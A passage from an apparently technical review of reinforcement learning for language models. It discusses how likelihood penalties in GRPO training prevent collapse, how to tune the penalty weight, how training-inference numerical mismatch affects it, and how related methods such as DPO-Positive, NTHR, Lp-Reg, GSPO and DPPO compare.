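| GRPO alone | 0.388 |
| Log-ratio term on all tokens | 0.398 |
| Log-ratio term on fallen tokens in all responses | 0.417 |
| Log-ratio term on fallen tokens in responses with positive advantage | 0.429 |

The full penalty scored 0.041 higher than a matched GRPO run. The main comparison uses the published GRPO score of 0.336 and shows a gain of 0.106, so more than half of that apparent benefit disappears when the baseline uses the same reward and search limit. The HotpotQA gains that Deng and colleagues report may be inflated for similar reasons. Li and colleagues also report GRPO scores for Llama models, where the penalty raised the average from 0.305 to 0.366 for the Base version and from 0.322 to 0.422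 for the Instruct version.

The same study provides some evidence against the idea that small drops are mostly harmless and that penalising them holds a model back. Li and colleagues varied how far a token's probability had to fall before the penalty applied. The model scored 0.442 when the penalty applied to any fall, 0.425 when it ignored falls of up to 20%, and 0.418 when it ignored falls of up to 40%. But a gate does not select drops by their size, and each score comes from a single run, so these results weaken the case against the token-level penalty without settling it.

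## Setting the strength and recognising too much or too little

The run still collapses if the penalty weight λ is too small, while too large a weight can preserve behaviours that training should remove. The published runs give a rough lower limit for λ but very little evidence about the upper limit.

### How much weight prevents collapse

Deng and colleagues trained a model with several weights and plotted the training reward. The second column shows the bonus that each weight gives a token whose likelihood has fallen, when half the tokens in the batch are protected.

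| Penalty weight λ | Bonus on the advantage | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Near step 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Near step 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | None by step 250, in the first version of the paper |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | None by step 500, in the revised version |

A weight of 0.01 does little because the bonus is small. In a group of five with both right and wrong responses, a right response has an advantage of at least 0.5, so for a token whose probability has fallen slightly, a bonus of 0.02 strengthens the push by at most 4%. The delay of 20 steps may be due to chance, since each weight had only one run. The smallest sufficient weight probably lies between 0.01 and 0.1.

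It isn't clear which model this applies to. The caption names Qwen2.5-7B-Base in the first version and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on NQ and HotpotQA in the revision, yet the two collapses come at the same steps in both versions. Two models could match by coincidence, but it seems more likely that the revision corrected the caption.

The sweep also covers only the gated penalty that each version uses by default. Nobody has published a sweep for the token-level penalty, which raises the likelihood of more tokens at the same λ and might work with a smaller λ. The one-line penalty for search agents, which has no gate, added a bonus of only 0.1 for each token whose likelihood had fallen, in a training run of 300 steps.

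For the revised experiments, Deng and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which got 0.3. In the first version, that model trained without collapse under the response gate at the default of 0.1, so it does not always need the higher value. The increase may be due to the change of gate, a longer run or ordinary variation between runs.

Because the sweep shows training reward, not test scores, it can rule out weights that are too small but can't identify the best one. A bonus of 0.2 to 0.4 is a reasonable starting point. Engineers should check the bonus again during training, because a fixed λ gives a smaller bonus as the protected share of the batch grows. That share tends to grow as the model improves, so the bonus can be at its weakest late in the run, when displacement speeds up.

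### A model that kept searching once

The clearest practical case of possible over-constraint is Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which trained stably with the penalty but made only one search per question throughout.

Deng and colleagues responded by easing the penalty on the tokens of the final answer. In the first version they removed it from those tokens altogether. In the revision they multiply it by

β = min(n / 2, 1)

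where n is the number of valid searches. An answer given without a search gets no protection, an answer after one search gets half, and an answer after two or more gets all of it. The penalty on reasoning and search queries stays as it was.

Easing the penalty on answer tokens raised the number of searches above two per question. The average score rose from 0.360 to 0.440 in the revised results table, although the text still gives 0.430, the figure from the first version. Llama-3.2-3B-Base also searched only once under the full penalty, and easing it on answer tokens raised the model's average from 0.374 to 0.427.

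Almost all of the gain came from multi-hop questions:

| Model | Single-hop, full penalty | Single-hop, answer eased | Multi-hop, full penalty | Multi-hop, answer eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, NQ and HotpotQA (first version) | 0.525 | 0.527 | 0.236 | 0.357 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, NQ only (first version) | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.171 | 0.282 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base (revised version) | 0.532 | 0.538 | 0.255 | 0.343 |

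These differences are far larger than those between the gates. They also don't depend on the tiny Bamboogle set, since the first-version gain for 3B-Base still averages 0.053 without it. In the Instruct row, the 2WikiMultiHopQA score rose from 0.193 to 0.320. The unusually low 0.193 had seemed to count against the response gate, but the score recovered under the same gate, which suggests that the search habit was the main cause of the low score.

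Easing the penalty may hurt performance on single-hop questions. In the same run, the score on NQ fell from 0.490 to 0.464, more than the choice of test questions would usually explain. Right answers to single-hop questions also need protection, and easing the penalty gave them less. Deng and colleagues applied the change only to models that were stuck at one search, so there is no evidence that it helps a model that already searches several times.

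Plain GRPO also kept 3B-Base at one search per question until the run collapsed, so the penalty did not remove an existing skill. The penalty kept the run from collapsing for long enough that the model could have learned to search a second time, but it did so only when the answer tokens were allowed to lose probability.

### Granularity or location

3B-Base stayed at one search under both the response gate and the turn gate, so the results don't support the explanation that the penalty was too coarse and that a finer gate would have let the model change.

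A gate would not help because it responds to any fall in likelihood, including one that training should cause. Suppose the model has retrieved one set of passages and can either answer or search again. To learn to search again, the model has to become less likely to answer at this point. This lowers the likelihood of the final turn in every correct response that answered after one search. The gate then opens, and the penalty opposes the change that training should make.

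So where the penalty applies seems to matter more here than its granularity. Besides relaxing a constraint, the revised rule encourages more searching, because it fully protects answers only after two searches. But removing the penalty from all answers, which doesn't encourage searching in this way, already brought 3B-Base to 0.430, so the added encouragement can't account for most of the gain.

The other complication is that the model's choice may come before its answer. The model usually writes some reasoning first, and a phrase there such as "based on the information provided" may already determine the answer. Easing leaves that phrase protected. The tag that opens the answer is also a decision point, and it would stay protected if an implementation eased only the words inside the tags, so engineers who copy the method should ease the opening tag too.

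Nobody has run the experiments that would distinguish between the explanations. One would relax the penalty on the same number of tokens elsewhere in the response, to check whether the gain comes from a weaker penalty overall. Another would keep the answer tokens protected and halve λ. If either increased the number of searches, the penalty's strength would be at least part of the problem.

### Signs of a weight that is too small or too large

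Reward is a late indicator of a weak penalty and an ambiguous indicator of a strong one, so it needs other measurements beside it.

| Measurement | Penalty too weak | Penalty too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rises, then drops suddenly | Levels off early, without a collapse |
| Log-likelihood of right responses | Falls while reward still rises | Steady or rising |
| Entropy | Rises faster and faster | Little change |
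| Probability ratios | Sudden spikes | Nearly all close to 1 |
| Searches per question | Steady until late | Stuck at an early value |

The left column is based on what Deng and colleagues saw in runs that collapsed. The right column is partly inference, because the published cases of over-constraint include fewer measurements. A steady number of searches appears in both columns, so you can't use it alone to tell the two failures apart.

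The drop in likelihood has to be measured on correct responses. The average drop in log-probability over everything the old policy might write equals the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is never negative. Any change to the policy, even an improvement, therefore produces a positive average drop. Engineers should worry when correct responses in mixed groups lose likelihood batch after batch, because training is supposed to make those responses more likely.

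Logged drops can also miss a failing run, since they are measured on responses that an earlier model wrote. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on a number puzzle while an old snapshot of the model kept supplying the rollouts. With one of their corrections, two of three runs ended less accurate than the starting model. Yet on text written by the old snapshot, these runs looked as close to healthy training as the others did.

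The damage showed only in responses the trained model wrote itself. Li and colleagues measured how far those responses diverged from the starting model, and how much of the divergence came from tokens the starting model had given a probability below 0.001. That share was at most 14% before the collapses and about 90% when they happened. The same check is easy to add to a run with a likelihood penalty, since it only involves sampling new responses periodically and scoring them with a saved early snapshot.

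The most direct sign that a penalty is too strong is that much of it acts on responses that are becoming more likely. For the token-level penalty, engineers can calculate the share of the total penalty that falls on protected responses whose overall likelihood rose. For the turn gate, they can count the responses that became more likely overall while at least one of their turns was penalised. A high share means the penalty is mostly opposing side effects of successful learning, though some of those side effects may be worth penalising. For the response gate, this measure is always zero, so engineers have to use the share of open gates instead.

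A flat reward may come from too strong a penalty, but the questions may also be too hard, or most groups may have uniform rewards and so no gradient. An early comparison with plain GRPO helps identify the cause. In tests by Wu and colleagues, for example, Qwen2.5-3B learned without a penalty but not with one. If plain GRPO remains stable for its first hundred steps, those steps are a usable reference.

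Later in a run, engineers can learn more by copying a checkpoint, halving λ in the copy and training both for 50 steps on the same questions. If the copy starts to search more or its reward rises, the original penalty was too strong. If correct responses in the copy begin to lose likelihood and nothing else changes, the original penalty was protecting them.

### When numerical noise looks like lost likelihood

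Some training setups save time by taking the old log-probabilities directly from the program that generated the rollouts instead of recomputing them with the training program. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* calls this "bypass". Because the two programs compute different log-probabilities for the same tokens, the measured drops differ from zero even at the first update, and the penalty responds to drops in likelihood that training did not cause.

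The three designs react to such noise very differently. The values in the next table are calculated, not measured. They assume an unchanged model and a 400-token response, with independent normal noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.05) on each token's drop. For the turn gate, they assume four turns of 100 tokens.

| Penalty | Expected penalty per token | Share of tokens pushed up |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 0.020 | 50% |
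| Turn gate | 0.011 | 27% |
| Response gate | 0.010 | 26% |
| Sequence hinge | 0.001 | 50% |

The token-level figure is the average positive part of a normal variable, which is about 0.4 times its standard deviation. The response gate is open half the time, which roughly halves the figure. The hinge adds up the noise across the response before taking the positive part. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √400 = 1, so its average positive part is about 0.4, or 0.001 per token.

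The hinge raises every token whenever the total is positive, so on average it pushes up as many tokens as the token-level penalty does, even though it looks almost immune to noise. The push is always upwards, although the noise itself has no direction. With λ = 0.2, the token-level penalty and the hinge behave at the first update like an always-on likelihood term with a weight of 0.1, and the gates like one with a weight of about 0.05. A weight of 0.1 did no visible harm in the short mathematics runs of Su and colleagues, but their term covered only correct responses. Here it would also make uniformly wrong responses more likely.

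Real noise departs from these assumptions in two ways. First, its mean is not zero, because the program that samples a token tends to have given that token a slightly higher probability than the other program would. The average gap is again a KL divergence, so it counts as a drop. For noise of 0.05, the gap is about 0.00125 per token, or 0.5 over 400 tokens, which raises the chance that the response gate opens from 50% to 69%.

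How much this matters depends on the sampling program's precision. Li and colleagues found a gap below 0.001 per token when the sampler used the 16-bit format BF16, and about 0.02 when it used the 8-bit format FP8. The FP8 gap stayed nearly constant during training and added up to 8.9 on long responses. A bias of that size would keep the response gate open almost all the time, so the gated penalty would turn into the token-level one, and the configuration wouldn't show the change.

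Second, noise is not equal across tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the log-odds that two programs gave to the same tokens. The size of the disagreement hardly depended on how confident the model was, but its effect on the probability did. If p is the probability in the training program and ε the shift in log-odds, the ratio between the two programs' probabilities differs from 1 by

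(1 − p) × (e^ε − 1)

A shift of 0.1 changes the log-probability of a token with p = 0.99 by about 0.001, and that of a token with p = 0.1 by about 0.09. Noise therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens, which also produce the largest gradients. Yu and colleagues found the shifts tightly concentrated around zero in a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a few shifts were very large, partly because the two programs sent the same token through different parts.

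The simplest remedy is to compute both log-probabilities with the training program, as when logging drops in likelihood. Li and colleagues show that one extra pass with the old weights splits the total discrepancy exactly into numerical disagreement and actual change in the model. The penalty should use only the change in the model. This applies even if the GRPO ratio uses the sampler's log-probabilities, because the penalty and the ratio don't need to share a baseline.

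A more thorough remedy is to prevent the disagreement by using matched low-level routines in both programs, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes. With Qwen3-8B, the two programs then gave bit-for-bit identical probabilities to every token tested.

### A fair test of the designs

The existing comparison used one run for each design and probably mixed two penalty weights. A better one is affordable with 3-billion-parameter models:

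1. Hold everything else constant: the questions, reward, search limit, preserving set, number of updates per batch and source of the old log-probabilities. Include plain GRPO under the same conditions.
2. Tune λ separately for each design, for example over 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Choose the best value on held-out questions and keep the seven test sets for the end. Train for at least 500 steps, since a weak penalty may only postpone a collapse.
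3. Add a comparison at matched average penalty size, to separate selectivity from strength. The size to match is the push, meaning λ times the share of protected tokens that receive it. If the response gate pushes up half as many tokens as the token-level penalty, a gated run at 0.2 belongs beside an ungated run at 0.1.
4. Repeat the chosen settings with new random seeds. Three runs of each give a first estimate of the variation, which then determines how many more are necessary.
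5. Run each design with and without easing on the answer tokens, since this choice has moved scores about ten times as much as the choice of gate has for 3B-Base.
6. Log the drops by turn, along with the number of searches, and report single-hop and multi-hop scores separately.

The fourth step can follow Li and colleagues, who trained each configuration three times, measured how much two independent runs of standard training differed, and expressed every other difference as a multiple of that amount. A lead of 0.007 would be easier to interpret if readers knew whether two runs of the same design typically differ by 0.002 or by 0.02.

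Checking the logs from the sixth step before looking at the scores could answer part of the question. If the response gate and the turn gate disagree on only a few percent of responses, a large difference in scores is more likely due to the seeds than the gates. If they disagree often, the logs will show which turns they disagree on and whether those turns contain the searches that the better-scoring model learned to make.

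## What related methods show about acting on tokens or on whole responses

Until someone runs that test, indirect evidence comes from other methods that can act on either tokens or whole responses. Some of these methods protect likelihood directly, while others only limit the size of an update, so their results apply to a likelihood penalty to different degrees.

### A hinge on the preferred answer

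The sequence hinge comes from DPO-Positive, a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) from Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper on the Smaug models. The hinge measures how far the preferred answer's likelihood has fallen since the start of training, and DPO-Positive subtracts λ times this amount from the likelihood gap that ordinary DPO widens. While the preferred answer is less likely than it was at the start, training pushes its likelihood up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected answer's likelihood down. The extra push stops once the preferred answer returns to its starting likelihood.

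*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compares the two methods on three models. The table's win rate is the percentage of answers that a language model preferred to GPT-4's, corrected for length. The last two columns give the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Win rate before training | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, DPO-Positive | Test change, DPO | Test change, DPO-Positive |
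|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.17 | 23.66 | 18.22 | −2.80 | +0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.84 | 21.72 | 15.92 | −3.25 | +1.38 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.50 | 8.96 | 4.42 | −1.58 | +1.28 |

DPO-Positive preserved the models' general abilities, but their win rates ended no better than they began, as would be expected if the method constrained training too much. However, its hinge penalty measured every drop in likelihood against the starting model, so it kept pulling the preferred answers back towards their original likelihood. A penalty measured against the old policy doesn't do this, so the result is a reason for caution about fixed references more than about whole-response penalties.

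The paper's own method, N-DPO, also works on whole responses and did better. It takes the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, adds the means for the two answers, and penalises any change in the sum. Its win rates for the three models were 25.48, 24.97 and 9.88, all higher than DPO's, and its test scores also held up better.

In Llama, ordinary DPO typically lowered the log-probability of the worst-affected token in a response by about 10, while most tokens changed by less than 2.5. N-DPO made these worst losses much smaller and left the overall distribution of token changes almost the same.

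The paper attributes this to the gradient of a log-probability, which it describes as inversely proportional to the token's probability. This overstates the effect, because the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, as with the token-level penalty. A token with probability 0.001 gets about 100 times the push of one with probability 0.99, but 400 tokens with probability 0.99 together get about four times the push of the single rare token.

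A response-level term can therefore repair single tokens without a rule for finding them, so the hinge and the token-level penalty differ less in practice once both are active. The paper analyzes only fixed preference pairs, not online training such as GRPO.

### Softening the push on wrong responses

Negative Token Hidden Reward (NTHR), which Deng and colleagues developed in their mathematics paper, addresses the cause of displacement rather than restoring the lost likelihood. For each token in a wrong response, they use their theorem to estimate how much lowering that token's likelihood would reduce the likelihood of the group's right responses. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, they multiply the token's advantage by a factor below 1, so GRPO lowers its likelihood less.

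For each correct response, Deng and colleagues calculate the average influence of its tokens on the likelihood of all the correct responses in the group. The threshold is the lowest of these averages multiplied by an adjustable factor.

In one of their examples, the question is how many odd primes are below 30. The wrong response lists the primes correctly but omits 29 from the odd numbers, so it counts eight instead of nine. The tokens with high estimates include "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which the right response must also use.

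Deng and colleagues repeated the single-update test with the push on the selected tokens set to zero. Right responses gained more likelihood than under GRPO on every question shown, with all three models. Removing the push from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly, which is good evidence that the larger gain depended on which tokens were chosen and not only on a weaker push on wrong responses.

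The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker. NTHR raised the five-benchmark average in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most, rising from 33.88% to 36.30%, but the gain came from one more correct answer on AIME and five more on AMC, another mathematics competition. Its average over the other three benchmarks fell.

NTHR acts during the update that causes the damage, so unlike a likelihood penalty, it works even when training uses each batch only once. But it only addresses damage within a group that contains both correct and incorrect responses, so it can't protect a group of only correct responses from updates on other prompts. It also requires the hidden embeddings of all the responses, which a likelihood penalty doesn't need.

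### Protecting unlikely words in wrong responses

GRPO can also suppress useful words because they appeared in a wrong response. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, were concerned about words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method, Lp-Reg, adds a penalty at a token only if three conditions hold:

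- The token's probability is among the lowest 1% in the batch, or 0.5% for their larger model.
- The token is more than 2% as likely as the most likely token at that position. Anything less likely counts as noise.
- The response has a negative advantage.

At these positions, Lp-Reg copies the model's next-token probabilities, sets those of the noise tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. The penalty is the KL divergence from this filtered copy to the model.

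Huang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics and reported each method's best average over five benchmarks:

| Model and updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | Lp-Reg | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base, one | 57.43 | no run | 60.17 | 57.51 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, eight | 51.13 | 55.05 | 57.08 | 57.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base, one | 48.56 | no run | 52.54 | 50.73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base, eight | 47.29 | 49.46 | 50.60 | 51.49 |

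Lp-Reg performed best only with one update per batch, the setting in which a likelihood penalty has no effect. Training the 32-billion-parameter model with Lp-Reg stayed stable for 3,000 steps.

In the experiments, entropy exploded and performance collapsed without the noise filter. Applying the penalty to correct responses as well as wrong ones still beat GRPO, but the model learned more slowly than when the penalty covered only wrong responses. Choosing the tokens where the model was most uncertain, instead of the least likely tokens, did not improve results.

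Lp-Reg probably doesn't work mainly by keeping the probabilities of unlikely tokens from falling. With one update per batch, the penalty equals −ln K, where K is the total probability of the tokens that pass the filter. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, "wait" has 0.03, and noise tokens share the remaining 0.02. The penalty pushes the logit of "wait" up by 0.0006, while GRPO pushes it down by 0.97 if the advantage is −1. Most of the penalty's upward push goes to the most likely token.

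Huang and colleagues found that words such as "wait" stayed more common under Lp-Reg. But the direct push is small, so the benefit may come largely from suppressing noise. This makes the results weak evidence for restoring lost likelihood token by token.

The noise filter is still worth considering for a likelihood penalty, though the combination is untested. The penalty pushes hardest on very unlikely tokens, so it would also restore the probability of a stray nonsense word in a correct response. To avoid this, the penalty could skip tokens that were less than 2% as likely as the leading token under the old policy. Filtering by current probabilities instead would remove protection from good tokens whose probability had collapsed.

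### Limits on how far an update can go

Many researchers have compared clipping individual tokens with clipping whole responses. Like GRPO's clipping, all these limits can stop a drop in probability from growing but cannot reverse it. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that such limits keep "corrective" updates, which move a token back towards its old probability. But those updates still have to come from the advantage.

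*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO; Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) clips a whole response when the geometric mean of its token ratios leaves a narrow range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the paper's experiment. For a response of 1,000 tokens, GSPO stops raising the likelihood of a correct response once it has risen by about 49%, and stops lowering the likelihood of an incorrect one once it has fallen by about 26%.

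"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO, which clips whole responses, with GRPO, which clips single tokens. In its main experiment, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained with four updates per batch. GSPO learned faster than GRPO on mathematics and programming, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The paper attributes this to noise in the ratios of single tokens. After each update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed, which made token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed an extra procedure that reused the old choice of experts, and GSPO did not.

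GSPO has outperformed GRPO on dense models as well as mixture-of-experts models. In the Lp-Reg experiments, which used dense models, GSPO beat GRPO by 2.2 and 3.9 points with eight updates per batch. For the 14-billion-parameter model, however, GRPO with one update per batch did better than GSPO with eight.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO training with and without its response-level weights. The training curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's clipping matters more than its weighting. This somewhat supports the idea behind the response gate, that a total over many tokens is a steadier basis for a decision than one token. But *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) warns that GSPO's tight clipping can hold back useful updates.

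DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization) instead refines the decision for each token. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) block an update only if it would move a token's probability further from its old value and the next-token distribution has already changed too much. Their simplest version measures this change by the absolute difference between the sampled token's old and new probabilities. The table shows where each method stops lowering a token's probability in a wrong response, assuming a GRPO clipping range of 0.2 and a DPPO threshold of 0.15.

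| Token's old probability | GRPO stops at | DPPO stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | No limit |

DPPO is slightly stricter with very likely tokens but lets an unlikely token's probability fall to nearly zero. A likelihood penalty measures drops on a logarithmic scale, so it does the reverse. If a useful search query with a probability of 0.10 also appears in wrong responses, DPPO does not protect it.

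Qi and colleagues also looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so stable training should approach 100% accuracy. Without a restriction, training collapsed. It became stable when they blocked updates to any token in a wrong response if that token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. The blocked updates made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to keep training stable.

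This is the strongest evidence that a few tokens can cause most of the harm, and it supports token-level detection. But it concerns tokens in wrong responses, whose likelihood GRPO lowers by design, so it doesn't show that an equally large drop in token likelihood would be as harmful in a correct response.

The limit worked only when Qi and colleagues measured change from the sampling program's probabilities. The run collapsed when they used probabilities recomputed by the training program. The limit has to cover the whole gap between the two programs, so it needs a different baseline from a likelihood penalty. A run can use both baselines, but it then loses the saving of roughly 25% of training compute that Qi and colleagues expect from not recomputing.

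*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, describes a mask that removes an entire wrong response from the GRPO loss if its average drop per token exceeds a threshold. The mask always keeps right responses. The quantity resembles the one behind the response gate, but DeepSeek uses it to stop lowering the likelihood of wrong responses, not to raise the likelihood of right ones. DeepSeek says the mask stabilised some runs but gives no figures.

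DeepSeek also changed the KL term, which made it a weaker safeguard against lost likelihood. The usual term pushes hardest on tokens far below their reference probability, which DeepSeek considers a source of noise. DeepSeek therefore multiplies the term by γ, the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. The push on the log-probability becomes γ × ln u, where u is the reference probability divided by the current one. If a token has fallen to one-ninth of both its old and its reference probability, the push is 0.24 times the KL weight instead of 8 times.

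### Token and response limits in one experiment

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares token-level and response-level masks on the same mathematics questions. The response-level masks come from Li and colleagues, who argue that masking single tokens leaves the model just as far from the policy that generated the response, so the whole response should be masked. Masking the whole response doesn't reduce that distance either, but it removes unreliable evidence from the update.

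The table gives the best average score on three years of AIME, with 16 attempts at each problem. One mask drops a response if its largest token divergence is too high, while the other uses the average token divergence.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token clipping | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| DPPO, token mask | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
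| Response mask, average | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| Response mask, largest | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

DPPO and the average-based response mask score nearly the same. DPPO leads on three models and trails on one, with gaps of 0.3 to 1.3 points, and one AIME problem is worth 1.1 points. The two methods also use different divergence measures and thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting on tokens rather than whole responses. Dropping a response because of its single worst token did badly on the largest model, which is a reason for caution about penalizing a whole response when the likelihood of one token drops sharply.

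Mao and colleagues' method, CPPO, acts on individual tokens but takes the rest of the response into account. It allows less change near the beginning, because early tokens affect everything after them, and less change to later tokens if earlier ones have already changed a lot. In a control with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Mao and colleagues applied the same divergence thresholds using whole-response masks instead. This performed about as well as DPPO and worse than CPPO.

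Shuffling CPPO's position-dependent thresholds among the tokens lowered accuracy, so their order mattered. A likelihood penalty could likewise give more weight to early tokens, especially in a search agent's first turn, where right and wrong responses are most alike. Nobody appears to have tried this. A softer version of CPPO, which reduced gradients near the threshold instead of cutting them off, scored about the same as the hard mask. This is mild evidence that the jump in a gated penalty is not a serious problem.

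### Averaging over tokens or responses

Even without a gate or a mask, training code must average the loss either over all tokens or within each response first. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options. Averaging over all tokens gives long responses more influence. If four right responses have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,000 each, the wrong responses get twice the total push, which can make displacement worse. Averaging within each response first removes this imbalance, but each token in a long response then counts for less.

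The balanced method averages over tokens separately for right and wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, at each run's best point and after its last step.

| Training questions and model | Token, best | Response, best | Token, last | Response, last | Balanced, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.95 | 35.78 | 33.64 | 34.46 | 34.24 |
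| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.76 | 49.47 | 43.60 | 44.81 | 46.95 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.39 | 34.05 | 32.92 | 31.72 | 33.19 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.42 | 48.12 | 43.49 | 46.14 | 46.40 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses vary more in length, and that response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong responses are longer than its right ones by a wider margin. The scores only partly support this. Token averaging peaked higher in three of the four settings, and response averaging finished higher in three of the four. The more consistent pattern is that token averaging lost more accuracy late in training.

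A likelihood penalty should use the same average as the GRPO loss, though these results don't show which average is better. Suppose half the responses are protected, they average 600 tokens, and λ is 0.2. If GRPO averages within responses but the penalty averages over all protected tokens, the bonus on a token whose likelihood has fallen is 0.13 in a 200-token response and 0.67 in a 1,000-token response. If the averages match and protected and unprotected responses have equal total weight, the bonus is 0.4 in both.

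### Replacing or supplementing a likelihood penalty

The choice of method depends first on the number of updates per batch. With only one update, a likelihood penalty has no effect, so NTHR is the closest alternative if training on a group's wrong responses lowers the likelihood of its right ones. It is worth trying on a short run first, because it adds computation and its tests used small models. With several updates, engineers can use both, since NTHR reduces the loss of likelihood caused by each group and the penalty counters the loss caused by other prompts.

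If the logs contain large falls in the probability of tokens in wrong responses, a DPPO-style limit should come before a penalty, because it restricts those updates directly, whereas a penalty would have to counteract them. GSPO is a sensible choice for mixture-of-experts models with unstable token ratios. A penalty can be combined with either method, and adding one to GSPO raised scores in the search experiments. The penalty is most useful when correct responses still lose likelihood despite the limit, or when many groups contain only correct responses and so get no gradient of their own.

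Lp-Reg was designed for runs in which entropy falls and the model stops trying unusual lines of reasoning. In the search agents' collapse, entropy rose, so a likelihood penalty fits that case better. Adding Lp-Reg makes sense mainly if entropy later falls too far.

For training on fixed preference pairs, N-DPO has better results than DPO-Positive.
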